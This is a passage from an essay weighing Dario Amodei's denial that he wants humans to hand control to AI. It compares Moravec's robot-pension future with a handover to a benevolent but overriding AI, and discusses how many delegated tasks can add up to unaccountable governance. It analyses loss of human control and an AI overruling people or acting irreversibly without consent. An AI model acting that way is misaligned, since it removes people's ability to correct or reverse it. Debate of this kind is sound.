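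Some of the evidence against Amodei sounds worse without its context. BNN Bloomberg, carrying a report from the news agency AFP, quotes his prediction in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will be ordering humans around. Mills explains that Amodei was talking about a research laboratory, with AI in the role of a professor who directs graduate students. Taking instructions from a professor doesn't involve giving up the right to vote.

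Mowshowitz looked for statements by Amodei that contradicted the denial. The closest he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. The slide doesn't prove much, since a chief executive may not have approved everything on a company's slides. Mowshowitz concluded that the denial matched Amodei's consistent public view.

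The passage about AI systems deciding what to reward in humans is harder to dismiss. Governments spend much of their time deciding who gets what, so an AI that distributed most of society's income would in effect be governing. But Amodei offered this as one of several possibilities, two years before the dispute, which isn't enough to show that he wants it. Williams is right that a reader could infer sympathy for handover from the essay, but that isn't reason enough to disbelieve a direct denial. Statements by Amodei's colleagues are evidence about Anthropic rather than about him.

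Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks has a more practical weakness, because enough tasks can add up to a policy. Suppose an AI sensibly approves each purchase of medicine for the National Health Service. After a year, it has decided how much the country spends on cancer and on dementia, though nobody put it in charge of health policy. The same could happen inside AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code by September. Amodei said that limits might be necessary on using AI to build its successors, since their abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control.

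Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar worry that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could keep all their legal powers but no longer know how to use them. Amodei and Altman both say they want people in control, but a promise not to hand over government doesn't prevent this loss of understanding.

### Moravec's pensioners under a handover

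Moravec imagined people living comfortably on a pension from the robot economy. Handing control to AI offers a similar life, but the two arrangements differ in who would hold power.

| | Moravec's retirement | Handover to a "God" | Amodei's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the vote? | People, who write the laws that robot companies must obey | Perhaps people, but the AI can ignore the result | People, through "legitimate democratic processes" |
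| Who can reverse the arrangement? | Voters, for as long as robot companies enforce the law | Nobody, unless the AI agrees | Voters, if they still understand the systems they depend on |
| What are people for? | Enjoying themselves and protecting their pension, until they "bow out" | Whatever they and the AI can find for them | Relationships and projects that needn't be useful |

A handover that worked would be far better for human survival than Moravec's plan, whose worst feature was that it left the pensioners defenceless against wild superintelligences from space. A powerful and truly benevolent AI could keep such machines away, and even the Night Watchman would do that.

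It would get there by giving up the vote, which was the best feature of Moravec's scheme. Moravec may have been too optimistic about what voters could achieve, but if Doreen's pension was too small, she and other voters could at least try to raise it, whereas under God she could only ask for more.

Teslo found almost no satisfying answers in San Francisco to how people might stay useful to one another. She describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said, but added that he lived in a bubble and wouldn't meet those people.

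Some people would enjoy a life without work, and Amodei is probably right that friends and family would matter more to most of them than a lost job. But many people find their purpose in looking after each other, which includes making decisions that other people depend on. Under a handover, Doreen could still visit a sick neighbour. But if the AI handled the neighbour's medicine, money and safety better than she could, and had the authority to overrule them both, she would be there only as company. The neighbour might be very glad of her company, and Doreen might find that enough, but if she didn't, they couldn't vote for anything else.
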